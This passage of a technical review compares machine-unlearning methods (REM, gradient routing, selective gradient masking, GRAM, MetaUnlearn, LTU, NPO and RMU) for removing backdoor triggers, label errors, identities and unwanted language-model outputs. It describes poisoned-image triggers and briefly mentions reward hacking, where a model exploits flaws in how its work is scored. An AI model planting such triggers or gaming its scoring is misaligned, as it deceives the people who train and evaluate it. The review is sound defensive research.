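2 · average over D of log(1 + r_D) − 2 · average over S of log(1 + r_S)

The first term rewards the combined network for fitting all the data, including the wrong labels. The second rewards θ₁ for not fitting the known bad examples. The only way to satisfy both on a known poisoned image is for θ₂ to supply the answer "airplane". (The paper prints the expression with the opposite sign, which matches its description only if training maximises it.)

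### Why undiscovered examples should follow

An undiscovered poisoned image has its own random mask, which overlaps the shared mask by chance. If a layer has 100 added channels and each mask uses 20 of them, the two masks will have about four channels in common. If these four already respond to the white pixels, they push the output towards "airplane" and lower the loss on the image, which leaves less error for θ₁ to correct by learning the trigger again.

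The loss on the known set also helps prevent θ₁ from relearning the trigger from undiscovered images. If θ₁ started to relearn it, it would also start to classify the known poisoned images as airplanes, which this second term penalises throughout the repair.

Neither argument works for random label errors, because a known error has nothing in common with an unknown one. An unknown error could still be memorised in its own part of θ₂, as under example-tied dropout, but the original model has already memorised it in θ₁, and the removal step doesn't target it. This is probably why REM did better on less regular behaviours at low discovery rates when Schoepf and colleagues started from a model trained with example-tied dropout. Averaged over all tasks, starting from that model raised the share of bad examples healed from 81.16% to 83.26% but lowered clean accuracy from 90.54% to 88.05%.

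### How REM compares with other methods

Schoepf and colleagues tested REM on their three tasks (random label errors, swapped labels and a trigger), again with 1,000 bad images and ten discovery rates. The main comparison uses a ResNet-9 at half its usual capacity on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on house numbers. Each run's score is the share of bad training images that the model now labels correctly, multiplied by its accuracy on clean test images. The table gives average scores over all runs.

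| Method | Healed, ResNet-9 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-9 | Score, ResNet-9 | Score, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.16% | 90.54% | 73.40 | 73.27 |
| NPO | 64.84% | 87.59% | 56.40 | 65.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.98% | 86.97% | 55.50 | 67.14 |
| Retraining | 53.61% | 90.46% | 48.52 | 56.36 |
| Fine-tuning | 49.08% | 90.69% | 44.51 | 54.07 |
| Scrub | 47.09% | 90.71% | 42.69 | 55.29 |
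| Bad Teacher | 46.17% | 90.23% | 41.60 | 52.40 |
| Potion | 49.39% | 53.06% | 36.16 | out of memory |
| No unlearning | 35.33% | 89.94% | 31.72 | 51.02 |

NPO and gradient ascent healed more than retraining but lost two or three points of clean accuracy. The methods that train on the retain set kept their clean accuracy but healed much less. REM healed more than either group and lost no clean accuracy. It took 10.7% of the original training time, compared with 0.2% for NPO.

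The transformer memorised fewer of the irregular errors, so every method started from a higher score and REM's lead over gradient ascent shrank from 18 points to six. With a full-sized ResNet-9, REM's score fell to 59.65, presumably because the larger network had memorised more of the individual errors in θ₁. REM still beat NPO, which scored 47.20, and retraining, which scored 40.41.

One experiment measured the trigger's effect during unlearning at a discovery rate of 50%. At the start, θ₁ gave the attacker's label to 99.0% of the poisoned images. After five passes, this had fallen to about 10%, while θ₁ and θ₂ together still gave the attacker's label. Schoepf and colleagues describe 10% as random chance. A perfect repair would also produce roughly 10%, because about a tenth of the poisoned images show airplanes and the attacker's label is correct for them.

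### How much the added parameters contribute

An ablation on the half-sized ResNet-9 tests the effects of the parts of step 3 separately. Variants without the redirection use ordinary fine-tuning of θ₁ on the retain set instead.

| Version | Healed | Clean accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full REM | 81.16% | 90.54% | 73.40 |
| Redirection, no NPO during repair | 78.94% | 90.55% | 71.38 |
| NPO during repair, no redirection | 77.31% | 90.39% | 69.82 |
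| Neither (NPO alone) | 64.84% | 87.59% | 56.40 |

Schoepf and colleagues call redirection essential, which seems too strong. REM scores 17 points more than NPO alone, but REM without redirection already gains more than 13 of those points. Redirection adds the other 3.6, a modest gain given standard errors of 1.4 and 1.9 on the scores with and without it. A developer who can't easily add parameters to a network could get most of the benefit by fine-tuning on the retain set while still pushing the model away from the known wrong answers.

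This result also suggests that the retain set is less dangerous than the failure of plain fine-tuning implies. When the behaviour is regular, any relearning shows up on the known examples as it happens, so the loss can counteract it.

Redirection might contribute more with better masks. REM's binary masks turn each channel either on or off for an example, and nothing makes an undiscovered poisoned image use the same channels as the known ones. Schoepf and colleagues suggest softer masks, which could let similar examples move towards using the same channels. They also tested an idealised version in which every bad example, discovered or not, had the shared mask. Its score was somewhat higher and is an upper limit on what better masks could achieve.

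### Limits of the REM results

An average over 30 combinations of task and discovery rate can hide complete failures. Gradient ascent has the third-best average on the ResNet-9, yet it failed across whole regions of those combinations. Schoepf and colleagues therefore also mapped the score for each combination, and REM showed no sudden breakdown.

The ranking of the other methods is less stable than it appears from the table. In a repeat with masks a quarter of the size, REM scored 76.38 and Potion came second with 67.68. The repeat probably used networks first trained with example-tied dropout, because mask size can't affect Potion otherwise. Potion scored 51.30 on such networks with the larger masks.

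All these tests used small image collections and planted errors, and REM needs the complete training data. Healing was also measured on training images. This matters little for the trigger, because healing on training images closely tracked healing on test images. But a high score on random errors means only that the model no longer repeats particular mistakes it had memorised.

REM also depends on the known set to represent the behaviour. A second trigger that appears in none of the known images would probably remain in θ₁.

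### Gradient routing: separating the behaviour during training

REM has to remove a behaviour from θ₁ before moving it elsewhere. A developer who expects a behaviour before training can instead try to keep it out of the main parameters from the start. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by controlling which parameters each training example can update.

Training normally computes how the loss depends on each unit in the network and passes this gradient backwards, layer by layer. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask on the way. If g(v) is the gradient that reaches a unit v when the network trains on example i, then

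g(v) = Σ_u mᵢ(v, u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

where the sum runs over the units u that take v as an input. With every mask value mᵢ at 1, this is ordinary training. A value of 0 stops the example from changing anything behind that connection. The network still uses all its units to make the prediction, so the mask affects only what it learns.

Cloud and colleagues remove a subject from a language model with a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. They add neurons to certain layers, train the model from scratch so that labelled examples of the subject mainly update those neurons, and then delete the added neurons. A few steps of fine-tuning repair the immediate damage from the deletion.

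Their main test used a model with 28 million parameters and a collection of simple children's stories. The subject to remove was forests, trees and woodlands, and a fifth of the stories mentioned at least one of these. The researchers labelled only some of those stories and treated the rest as ordinary, so the labelled share corresponds to the discovery rate α.

The researchers compared gradient routing with data filtering, which deletes the labelled stories and trains on the rest, as in retraining without the known set. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust method when the researchers tried to restore the lost ability by training on 64 forest stories. Whenever some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, both before and after this further training. However, gradient routing worsened performance on other stories, and the effect grew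 with the amount of data routed.

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation for this advantage, which they call absorption. It has three stages.

1. Labelled forest stories create features in the added neurons that help to predict text about forests.
2. These features are also active on unlabelled forest stories, where they reduce the prediction error.
3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same features.

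The argument is the same as for undiscovered images in REM, but here the added neurons take part in every prediction and don't depend on chance overlap between masks. DEMix, a rival design, instead gives each kind of data its own module and activates only one module per layer at a time. Unlabelled forest stories therefore pass only through the module for ordinary stories, which learns about forests from them. As a result, deleting the forest module removed the ability only when every forest story had a label.

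Absorption can also extend a narrow set of labels to related material. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 word fragments connected with virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". After deleting the reserved neurons, they fine-tuned the model on ordinary text and then retrained it on two virology texts. Its loss remained 0.182 higher on virology but only 0.032 higher on ordinary text. The virology gap was still 0.171 when they excluded the 20 fragments, so the effect extended beyond those words. However, before the fine-tuning, the deletion had harmed performance on ordinary text more than on virology, raising the loss by 1.94 and 1.69 respectively.

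The lowest labelling rates come from a much simpler setting. An agent on a five-by-five grid learned to walk to one of two kinds of square, a "diamond" that the researchers wanted it to reach or a "ghost" that they didn't. Its network had a separate module for each. Each labelled episode updated only the matching module and trained a gate to select that module. Unlabelled episodes updated the network in the usual way. After training, the researchers used only the diamond module. It performed usefully with labels on 1% of squares, and at 5% it matched methods that had six times as many labels. With few labels, filtering, which trained only on the labelled episodes, failed to learn the task however long it trained. An idealised version that could see every outcome did eventually learn the task from a similarly reduced share of the episodes, so a shortage of episodes doesn't explain the failure.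 Cloud and colleagues warn that deleting a module won't leave coherent behaviour in every network.

### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), written with researchers at Anthropic, presents a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The method reserves a few attention heads and neurons in each layer of a transformer and sorts the training data into three groups.

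| Training data | Reserved parameters in the prediction | Parameters that the data update |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | active | reserved only |
| Unlabelled | active | all |
| Labelled as safe | switched off | main only |

Training on the safe examples teaches the model to work without the reserved parameters, so deleting them does less damage. The method masks the parameter updates directly. The earlier version blocked gradients as they passed through the network, which distorted the updates to other parameters and still let some information from labelled examples reach the main parameters.

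Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. They left part of the Spanish unlabelled and measured how much the main parameters had learned from it. To do so, they trained ordinary models on the English plus varying amounts of Spanish, and found the amount that matched the first model's loss on Spanish text.

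With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the training data contained 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (a token is a word or part of one). After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained with 965,000 Spanish tokens. The second figure divided by the first, which the paper calls leakage, is about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. For data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter missed.

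Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues contrast this with poisoning research, which found that the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If both trends continued, larger models would need more accurate filters, while gradient masking would tolerate more missing labels. But the models tested were all very small, and an eightfold range of sizes is little to extrapolate from.

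The method made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final loss on English matched that of a filtered model about 80% of the way through training.

A second test used Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The researchers labelled articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier and tried to remove biology. Some biology was naturally left unlabelled, such as biological facts in articles about medicine. At any level of general knowledge, gradient masking left the model with less biology than filtering did, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. Gradient masking needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general performance. Restoring the biology took 350 training steps, the same as for the stricter filter, compared with 50 for a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations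 of the subject.

### Half the labels missing

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) made the latest comparison with filtering in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, gives every layer a small removable module for each sensitive subject. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text and code, plus material on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

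In GRAM, labelled material always updates its own module but updates the shared parameters only some of the time. Unlabelled material activates and updates all the modules and the shared parameters. The measure of remaining knowledge was the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss on the subject. With labels on half of the data, this fraction was 0.60 for GRAM. It was 0.85 both for filtering and for a method that trains a model on filtered data and then adds each subject through a separate small adapter.

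A score of zero on this scale is unrealistic because general language skill helps with any subject. In a fully labelled test on children's stories, a filtered model scored 0.65 on a topic it had never trained on. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM and filtering achieved similar removal in models of up to 5 billion parameters when all the labels were present, but they did not repeat the missing-label test at those larger sizes. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, describes the results as preliminary and is not sure it will ever use the method in its production models.

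### How good is the evidence for absorption?

Several experiments have found that gradient routing has an advantage over filtering, but the explanation for it is less certain. The most direct support comes from Shilov and colleagues, who measured how strongly different texts would update each part of their bilingual model. Without masking, Spanish text mostly updated the reserved parameters and English text mostly updated the main parameters. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the main parameters, which fits poorly with the very low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates also matters.

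They also took this measurement on a model that had finished training with every Spanish text labelled. It shows that a well-separated model tends to stay separated, but not whether a few labelled examples can start the separation while many unlabelled ones work against it.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found less support for absorption. It applies routing to reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. In exploratory tests in toy environments, the size of the updates did not differ strongly between the two sets of parameters, and the paper describes its evidence for absorption as weak. Unlabelled examples also update the removable parameters, so useful skills may settle there and be lost when those parameters are removed. In some cases the method failed to remove the hacking. Roland and colleagues attribute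 GRAM's advantage to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

### What the developer must know before training

Example-tied dropout requires no knowledge of the bad examples, but the developer has to adopt it before training and it doesn't stop triggers. Gradient routing needs some labelled examples of the behaviour when training starts, and the developer has to decide which parameters to reserve and how many. Cloud and colleagues found the results sensitive to these choices. Selective gradient masking also needs examples that the developer is confident are free of the behaviour, and these made up a quarter of the English text in the bilingual test.

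These requirements suit subjects that a developer can foresee, such as virology, but not a fault like the crossed sevens, which is discovered only after training. The method also assumes that the labelled examples are representative. In the tests on stories, labels were missing at random, and Roland and colleagues list errors that follow a pattern as an open problem. A filter that overlooks one kind of virology text would make such errors.

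The small number of labels is another obstacle. Leakage in the bilingual model is low when at least 60% of the Spanish is labelled, and the GRAM result holds when half of the data is labelled. With only 15 known sevens out of 500, the reserved parameters would receive very few labelled updates early in training, so the main parameters might well learn the behaviour first.

For developers willing to retrain, Schoepf and colleagues suggest keeping the known examples in the data instead of deleting them, and giving them a shared mask. The known examples would then train a removable set of channels, which might also capture the unknown examples. When the researchers did this with every poisoned image known, the channels captured the trigger. They have not tested it with only some of the poisoned images known.

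## Training a model to unlearn from one example

Gradient routing must be set up before training, but a developer who has already trained a model can still prepare for removal requests if the training data are available. They can use meta-learning, which means practising on many similar tasks so that the resulting procedure also works on a new one. In unlearning, each task is a simulated removal request. The developer updates the model using only one example, checks the result against the full data and improves the procedure. The procedure should then work on a real request that comes with a single example.

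### Forgetting a person from one photograph

De Min and colleagues built a method of this kind, MetaUnlearn, to remove a person from an image classifier. In their scenario, a company deletes its training photographs after training, and someone who appears in them later asks to be forgotten and sends one photograph. The full set is every training image of that person. The researchers kept the submitted photograph out of training, so it is not part of the full set and the discovery rate is, strictly, zero.

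The tests use three face datasets. CelebA-HQ and CelebA contain images of celebrities, about 5 and 20 per person respectively, and the classifier predicts 40 attributes of each face. MUFAC contains family photographs, about 10 per person and often taken years apart, and the classifier sorts them into eight age groups. MUFAC comes from *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks* (2023), which chose tasks where the right answer does not depend on who the person is.

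A classifier does somewhat better on people it trained on. The classifiers here predict facial attributes, not names, so forgetting a person means removing that advantage. In one CelebA-HQ test, the original model scored 83.0 on the training images of 20 people, and a model retrained without them scored 78.6, so the advantage to remove was 4.4 points. The score is mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks faces that have an attribute above faces that don't.

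### How the practice works

MetaUnlearn trains a small network, h, whose output serves as the loss for unlearning. It trains h after the classifier is fully trained, while the data still exist.

1. Pick a group of people at random from the training data and take one photograph of each.
2. Run these photographs through the classifier and pass the results to h, which returns a single positive number.
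3. Change a copy of the classifier by one gradient step that lowers this number.
4. Measure the copy's ordinary loss on the chosen people's training images and on validation images of other people.
5. Use the result to adjust h, discard the copy and start again with different people.

In most tests, the practice went through everyone in the training data three times. The developer can then delete the data. When a real request arrives, the method applies steps 2 and 3 once to the classifier itself, using the supplied photographs P:

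θ′ = θ − η · ∇_θ h(f_θ(P))

Here θ and θ′ are the classifier's weights before and after the step, and η is the step size. For each photograph, h receives the classifier's outputs, its internal features, a code for the person's identity and the correct labels.

Ideally, step 4 would compare the copy with a model retrained without the chosen people, but that would require a new retraining for every practice request. De Min and colleagues use a cheaper standard. A retrained model would treat the chosen people's images like any other unseen images, so the loss on both should be about the same. With L_f as the average loss on the images to forget and L_v as the average loss on validation images, h is adjusted to minimise

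(L_f(θ′) − L_v(θ′))² + (L_f(θ′) − L_v(θ))²

The full version also multiplies each loss by one minus the model's accuracy on the same images. The second term matters most because, with the first term alone, both losses can rise together, and the step wrecked the classifier. The formula leaves out the retain set because, when the researchers added a requirement to preserve performance on it, the resulting step hardly changed the model. This is probably because each practice request removes so few images that the retain set is almost identical to the full training data.

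### Results on faces

The main summary score, Tug of War, comes from Zhao and colleagues. It takes the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the retained, forgotten and test images, subtracts each gap from one, and multiplies the three results. A perfect match scores 100. De Min and colleagues compared MetaUnlearn with three other methods that can run on the supplied photographs alone: SSD and two methods based on gradient updates, PGU and JiT. The "best rival" column gives the highest score among these three.

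| Dataset and people forgotten | Forgotten images: original | After MetaUnlearn | Retrained | Score for doing nothing | MetaUnlearn | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, 20 | 83.0 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 95.6 |
| CelebA-HQ, 50 | 83.8 | 82.5 | 79.1 | 94.8 | 95.9 | 94.9 |
| CelebA, 5 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 79.1 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| CelebA, 10 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 80.4 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
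| MUFAC, 5 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 70.0 | 70.3 | 70.8 | 70.3 |
| MUFAC, 10 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 76.8 | 76.7 | 79.1 | 79.0 |

De Min and colleagues describe MetaUnlearn as more consistent than the other methods, which is fair. SSD ruined the classifier on CelebA and MUFAC, and JiT did serious damage on CelebA-HQ. But leaving the model unchanged scores nearly as high as MetaUnlearn. Its clearest success was with 50 people on CelebA-HQ, where it removed 1.3 of the 4.7 points it should have. On CelebA, it removed almost nothing. With ten people on MUFAC, it removed about a third of the advantage, but accuracy on test images fell from 77.4% to 74.1%.

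The missing images account for much of this weakness. Bad Teacher, which had the whole training set, lowered accuracy on the five forgotten people in MUFAC from 99.3% to 67.3%, close to the retrained model's 70.0%.

The method may also depend on the type of network. De Min and colleagues used a vision transformer pretrained on a large, general image collection. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, reran MetaUnlearn on a ResNet-18. It scored 72.9 for 20 people on CelebA-HQ, while their untouched model would score about 95 by the same formula. For 50 people MetaUnlearn scored 92.8, roughly the same as the untouched model.

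### When the photograph is unlike the training images

One photograph can't represent everything the model learned about a person. De Min and colleagues measured the distance, in the classifier's internal features, between each supplied photograph and the average of that person's training images. They compared the unlearned models' accuracy on the forgotten images, averaged over the three best methods, with the retrained model's. As the distance grew, the difference rose from −1.1 to +2.4 points, so the methods forgot slightly too much when the photograph was typical and too little when it was unusual.

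Too much forgetting is also a privacy risk. If a model does worse on someone's photographs than on those of people it never trained on, an attacker can infer that the person was in the training data and asked to be removed.

De Min and colleagues attribute MUFAC's difficulty to age differences, since a photograph of a teenager may have little in common with the same person's baby pictures. This is an ordinary failure to generalise, in which the update affects images that resemble the known one and misses the others. Accuracy also fell more for retained people who resembled the forgotten ones. On CelebA-HQ, it fell by 2.4 points for the most similar people and 1.5 points for the least similar.

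### Removing the person or hiding membership

The researchers also ran a membership inference attack, set to wrongly flag only one unseen image in 10,000. With 50 people on CelebA-HQ, the attack identified 6.10% of the forgotten training images before unlearning and 0.04% afterwards. So MetaUnlearn removed nearly all the evidence this attack relies on, but only slightly more than a quarter of the accuracy advantage.

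The difference is clearer in a CelebA test with a single person, where accuracy on that person's training images was 83.5 before and after unlearning, while the attack's success fell from 5.26% to 0.01%. Each person has about 20 images, so 5.26% is roughly one image and the drop may not mean much. The unchanged accuracy is no evidence that the model forgot anything.

De Min and colleagues take the attack's very low success rates on MUFAC as a sign of good privacy protection, but these rates can't show that unlearning worked, because the attack's success rate was just as low before unlearning. It was 0.04% on the original model, even though that model classified 99.3% of the five people's images correctly, compared with only 70.0% for the retrained model.

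Fan and colleagues got a similar result with a different method, which stores an average feature vector for each person in an external memory, deletes the entry on request, and then fine-tunes the model on the supplied photograph and the retain set. When they used it to remove five people from MUFAC, a membership attack did little better than chance, but the model still scored 82.0 on those people's images, compared with 50.9 for the retrained model. They warn that such an attack result does not establish complete removal.

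These experiments are therefore better evidence for hiding membership than for removing an identity. None of them tests whether the classifier's internal features still distinguish the person from others. Identity removal is easier to test in models that output the identity. *IREU* (2026) removes people from a portrait generator and measures how closely the generated faces resemble them. It reports that the removal also works on photographs of the same person not used for unlearning. *Single Image Unlearning* (2024) fine-tunes an image-and-text model on one picture so that it stops recognising what the picture shows. Neither method uses simulated requests, so practising on them is not the only way to achieve removal from very few images.

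### Learning from the remaining data and from attacks

*Learning to Unlearn for Robust Machine Unlearning* (Huang, Foo and Liu, 2024) uses meta-learning for a different purpose. Its method, LTU, receives every example to be forgotten and a small part of the remaining data. LTU tests each update during the real unlearning request before applying it, with no separate practice stage.

LTU first takes a trial step on a copy of the model, training it to give random labels to the forgotten images. It then measures the copy's loss on several batches of remaining data. The real update minimises

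L_forget(θ) + Σᵢ L_keep,i(θ − η∇L_forget(θ))

The first term rewards forgetting. The second measures how well the model would still perform on batch i after the trial step, which favours ways of forgetting that do little harm elsewhere. Some batches are random, and others contain the remaining images most similar to the forgotten ones, because the model's performance on those is the easiest to damage.

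A second pair of steps uses models trained for membership inference. LTU takes the trial step against one of these models and tests the copy against another, so that the update doesn't merely fool a single attack. If the resulting gradient g_f conflicts with the gradient g_r for preserving performance, LTU removes the conflicting part:

g_f′ = g_f − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

The table shows results for forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The last column replaces the trial steps with ordinary training.

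| | Retrained | LTU, 30% of remaining data | LTU, 10% of remaining data | No trial steps, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on forgotten images | 5.24% | 4.37% | 5.43% | 18.09% |
| Accuracy on remaining images | 100.00% | 99.83% | 92.33% | 91.24% |
| Accuracy on test images | 94.26% | 93.95% | 89.89% | 90.22% |
| Time in minutes | 43.3 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

LTU aims to generalise from a sample of the remaining data to all of it, and from the attacks used in training to other attacks. Huang and colleagues tested the second kind of generalisation properly by keeping the evaluation attack out of the method. Neither kind involves unseen instances of a behaviour, because the forgotten images are a random sample with nothing in common and the goal is untraining.

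With only 15 of the 500 crossed sevens known, LTU would probably preserve the fault. A tenth of the retain set would contain about 48 of the undiscovered crossed sevens, all labelled 2. These are the remaining images most similar to the known examples, so LTU would select them for its batches and train the model to keep classifying them as 2s.

Meta-learning can target other kinds of generalisation too. *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning* (2026) applies trial unlearning steps to the language part of a vision-language model, using only text, then evaluates them by the whole model's behaviour. The designer's choice of which kind of generalisation to train for determines what the method can be expected to do.

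### Practising for behaviours nobody expected

Training on simulated requests helps only if they resemble the real one. In the face experiments they resemble it very closely, because every request, simulated or real, removes people from the same classifier. The simulated requests even include the people who later ask to be forgotten, so although MetaUnlearn receives only one photograph with the real request, it has already used that person's other photographs to train h. The results therefore don't show how well h would work for someone left out of the simulated requests, which would be the mildest kind of unexpected request.

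De Min and colleagues varied the number of people per request. Practising with 50 people and then forgetting 20, or the reverse, changed the score by at most 0.2 points, and similar mismatches on CelebA changed it by at most 0.3. This shows that the method tolerates requests of a different size, but not necessarily of a different kind. They also tested only one request per model. A second request would apply h to weights that the first had already changed.

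The crossed sevens would be much harder to prepare for. Face datasets list who is in each photograph, so a developer can simulate thousands of requests. Nobody had labelled the sevens as crossed or uncrossed, and a developer who didn't suspect a problem would have no reason to. The developer could practise removing whole digits or clusters of similar images, but those images have correct labels, so there would be no fault to correct.

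The target used in step 4 would also be wrong. MetaUnlearn tries to give the forgotten images the same loss as ordinary unseen images, which makes sense when their labels are correct. A model trained without the fault would rarely classify a crossed seven as a 2, so its loss on that label should be very high. Matching the low loss on ordinary digits would preserve the fault. The developer would need a different target, such as the correct label.

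A more promising approach might be to plant practice faults deliberately, such as many different triggers, and learn an update that removes each one using only a few examples. This would take more training than practising on faces, because the model has already been trained on everyone in the photographs, whereas each fault would have to be trained into it first. If the developer planted the faults in a separate model to keep the real one clean, the learned update would also have to transfer between models. Practice on patches in the corner of an image might not help against a faint wave over the whole image, a trigger that was also harder to remove with Potion.

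## Suppressing known outputs in language models

Developers of large language models usually can't identify the training text behind an unwanted behaviour, such as explaining how to steal a car, so they collect or write examples of the unwanted output and train the model to stop producing them. As Triantafillou and colleagues note, these examples may never have been in the training data. The known set is then a sample of the model's possible outputs, and the discovery rate α can't be calculated because nobody can count the full set.

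The main question is still whether removal spreads from the known examples to the unknown ones, and the findings of two research groups appear to conflict. One group found that when training suppresses an answer, its probability moves to paraphrases of that answer. The other found that suppressing 100 harmful answers also stopped the model from answering 100 other harmful questions.

### Gradient ascent and NPO

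A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written p_θ(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Gradient ascent lowers this probability by minimising

L_GA(θ) = average over (x, y) in S of log p_θ(y | x)

Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign reversed. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering the answer's probability even after the model has stopped giving that answer. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Kemou Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model trained this way answered every question the paper shows with the word "always" repeated dozens of times, including a question about which city the Acropolis is in. Three standard measures of how much the model still remembered were all 0.00, the best possible result.

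Developers usually add a retain term to limit this damage:

L(θ) = L_GA(θ) + λ · average over retain examples of −log p_θ(y | x)

The second part, weighted by λ, is ordinary training on outputs that the model should keep. These retain examples can come from the original training data or from other harmless text. According to Li and colleagues, the first part still tends to dominate the updates, which hurts the model's general performance.

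Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which REM uses for its removal step, changes the first part. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. NPO minimises

L_NPO(θ) = average over S of (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient for one example is the gradient used in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

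The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. Suppose the original model gives an unwanted answer with probability 0.5.

| Current probability | r | Weight, gradient ascent | Weight, NPO with β = 1 | Weight, NPO with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
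| 0.0005 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.67 |

With β = 1, NPO almost stops lowering the answer's probability once the answer is a hundred times less likely, which is too early for long answers. If training only halves the probability of each token in a 20-token answer, r falls to about one in a million. The weight is then 0.000002 with β = 1 but 0.4 with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Developers normally add the retain term to NPO as well.

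Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal states instead of its output probabilities. Let h_θ(t) be the output of one chosen layer at token t, h₀(t) the same output in the original model, and u a random vector. RMU minimises

w · average over unwanted text of ‖h_θ(t) − c·u‖² + average over harmless text of ‖h_θ(t) − h₀(t)‖²

where w and c are constants. The first part drives the layer's output on unwanted text towards a meaningless direction, so the later layers have nothing useful to work with. The second keeps the layer unchanged on harmless text. A related method, Circuit Breaker, pushes the internal states on unwanted text to be at right angles to their original direction.

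### From a suppressed answer to its paraphrases

Li and colleagues studied how suppression spreads to paraphrases using TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. Each author has 20 questions on details such as birthplace, genre and awards. A model can learn these facts only by fine-tuning on TOFU, so researchers can train a reference model without the authors to be forgotten. Li and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, forget 10% of the data.

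One question is which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The original model answered that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO reduced the probability of this answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and a measure of word overlap with it from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model still gave the same language, answering, "She mainly writes in English."

Li and colleagues explain this by the fact that the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. When training lowers one of them, others have to rise, and the answers that were already likely rise most. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model chooses between four complete answers, each with its own score, and converts the scores into probabilities in the usual way. One step of gradient ascent with step size η lowers the suppressed answer's score by η(1 − p), where p is its probability. It raises the score of every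 other answer by η times that answer's own probability. With η = 1, three steps have this effect:

| Answer | At the start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She typically writes in English" (suppressed) | 60% | 44% | 24% | 7% |
| "She mainly writes in English" | 30% | 44% | 65% | 84% |
| "She writes in Chinese" | 5% | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| "She writes in French" | 5% | 6% | 6% | 4% |

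The suppressed sentence now has almost no probability, but the chance that the model answers "English" has risen from 90% to 92%. NPO makes smaller steps in the same direction. In a real model the two English sentences share weights, so lowering the probability of one also tends to lower that of the other, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

Li and colleagues sampled many answers from the original model, sorted them into three groups by probability, and tracked each group during unlearning. Gradient ascent and NPO both at first raised the probability of the most likely group, which was also the closest in meaning to the suppressed answers. Gradient ascent later broke the model, while NPO kept the probability in that group. The researchers also used another language model to rate how similar the answers were in meaning. NPO's answers were rated almost as close to the originals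 as the most likely paraphrases were, and much closer than the answers of a model retrained without the forgotten data.

Some of the individual examples are weaker evidence than this comparison. In one, the larger Llama 3.1 8B still connected an author's work to Taipei, but the question included the fact that he grew up there. In a more convincing example, the model was asked for a book by Xin Lee Williams with a certain theme and named "The Village That Vanished", an invented title that it could hardly have guessed.

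Triantafillou and colleagues ask whether this is a failure of NPO, since nobody has said whether NPO is meant for untraining or unlearning. On this benchmark it appears to fail at both. The data to be forgotten contain everything the model was taught about the chosen authors, so both goals have the same reference model. NPO's answers reveal more than that model's do.

### Suppressing the paraphrases too

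Li and colleagues propose suppressing the model's own likely answers as well as the known examples. Their token-level method, BS-T, spreads the suppression at each position across the unwanted token and the model's most likely alternatives. Their sequence-level method, BS-S, samples one to five complete answers to each question and adds them to the known set. Yoon and colleagues similarly used a generator to extend a set of 15 crossed sevens, but a language model can generate the missing examples itself.

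Li and colleagues tested three sizes of model, each forgetting 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. The table shows two of these nine combinations: the smallest model forgetting 10%, and the largest forgetting 1%. A higher forgetting score means the model retains less of the data it was meant to forget. Utility also includes how fluent the model's answers are.

| Method | Forgetting, 1B model, 10% | Utility | Forgetting, 8B model, 1% | Utility |
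|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| BS-T | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| BS-S | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Retraining | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

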